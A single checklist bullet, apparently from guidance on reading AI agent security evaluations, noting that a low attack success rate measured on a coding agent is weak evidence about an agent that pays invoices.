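- *Does the test resemble the planned use?* A low attack success rate for a coding agent is weak evidence about an agent that pays invoices.
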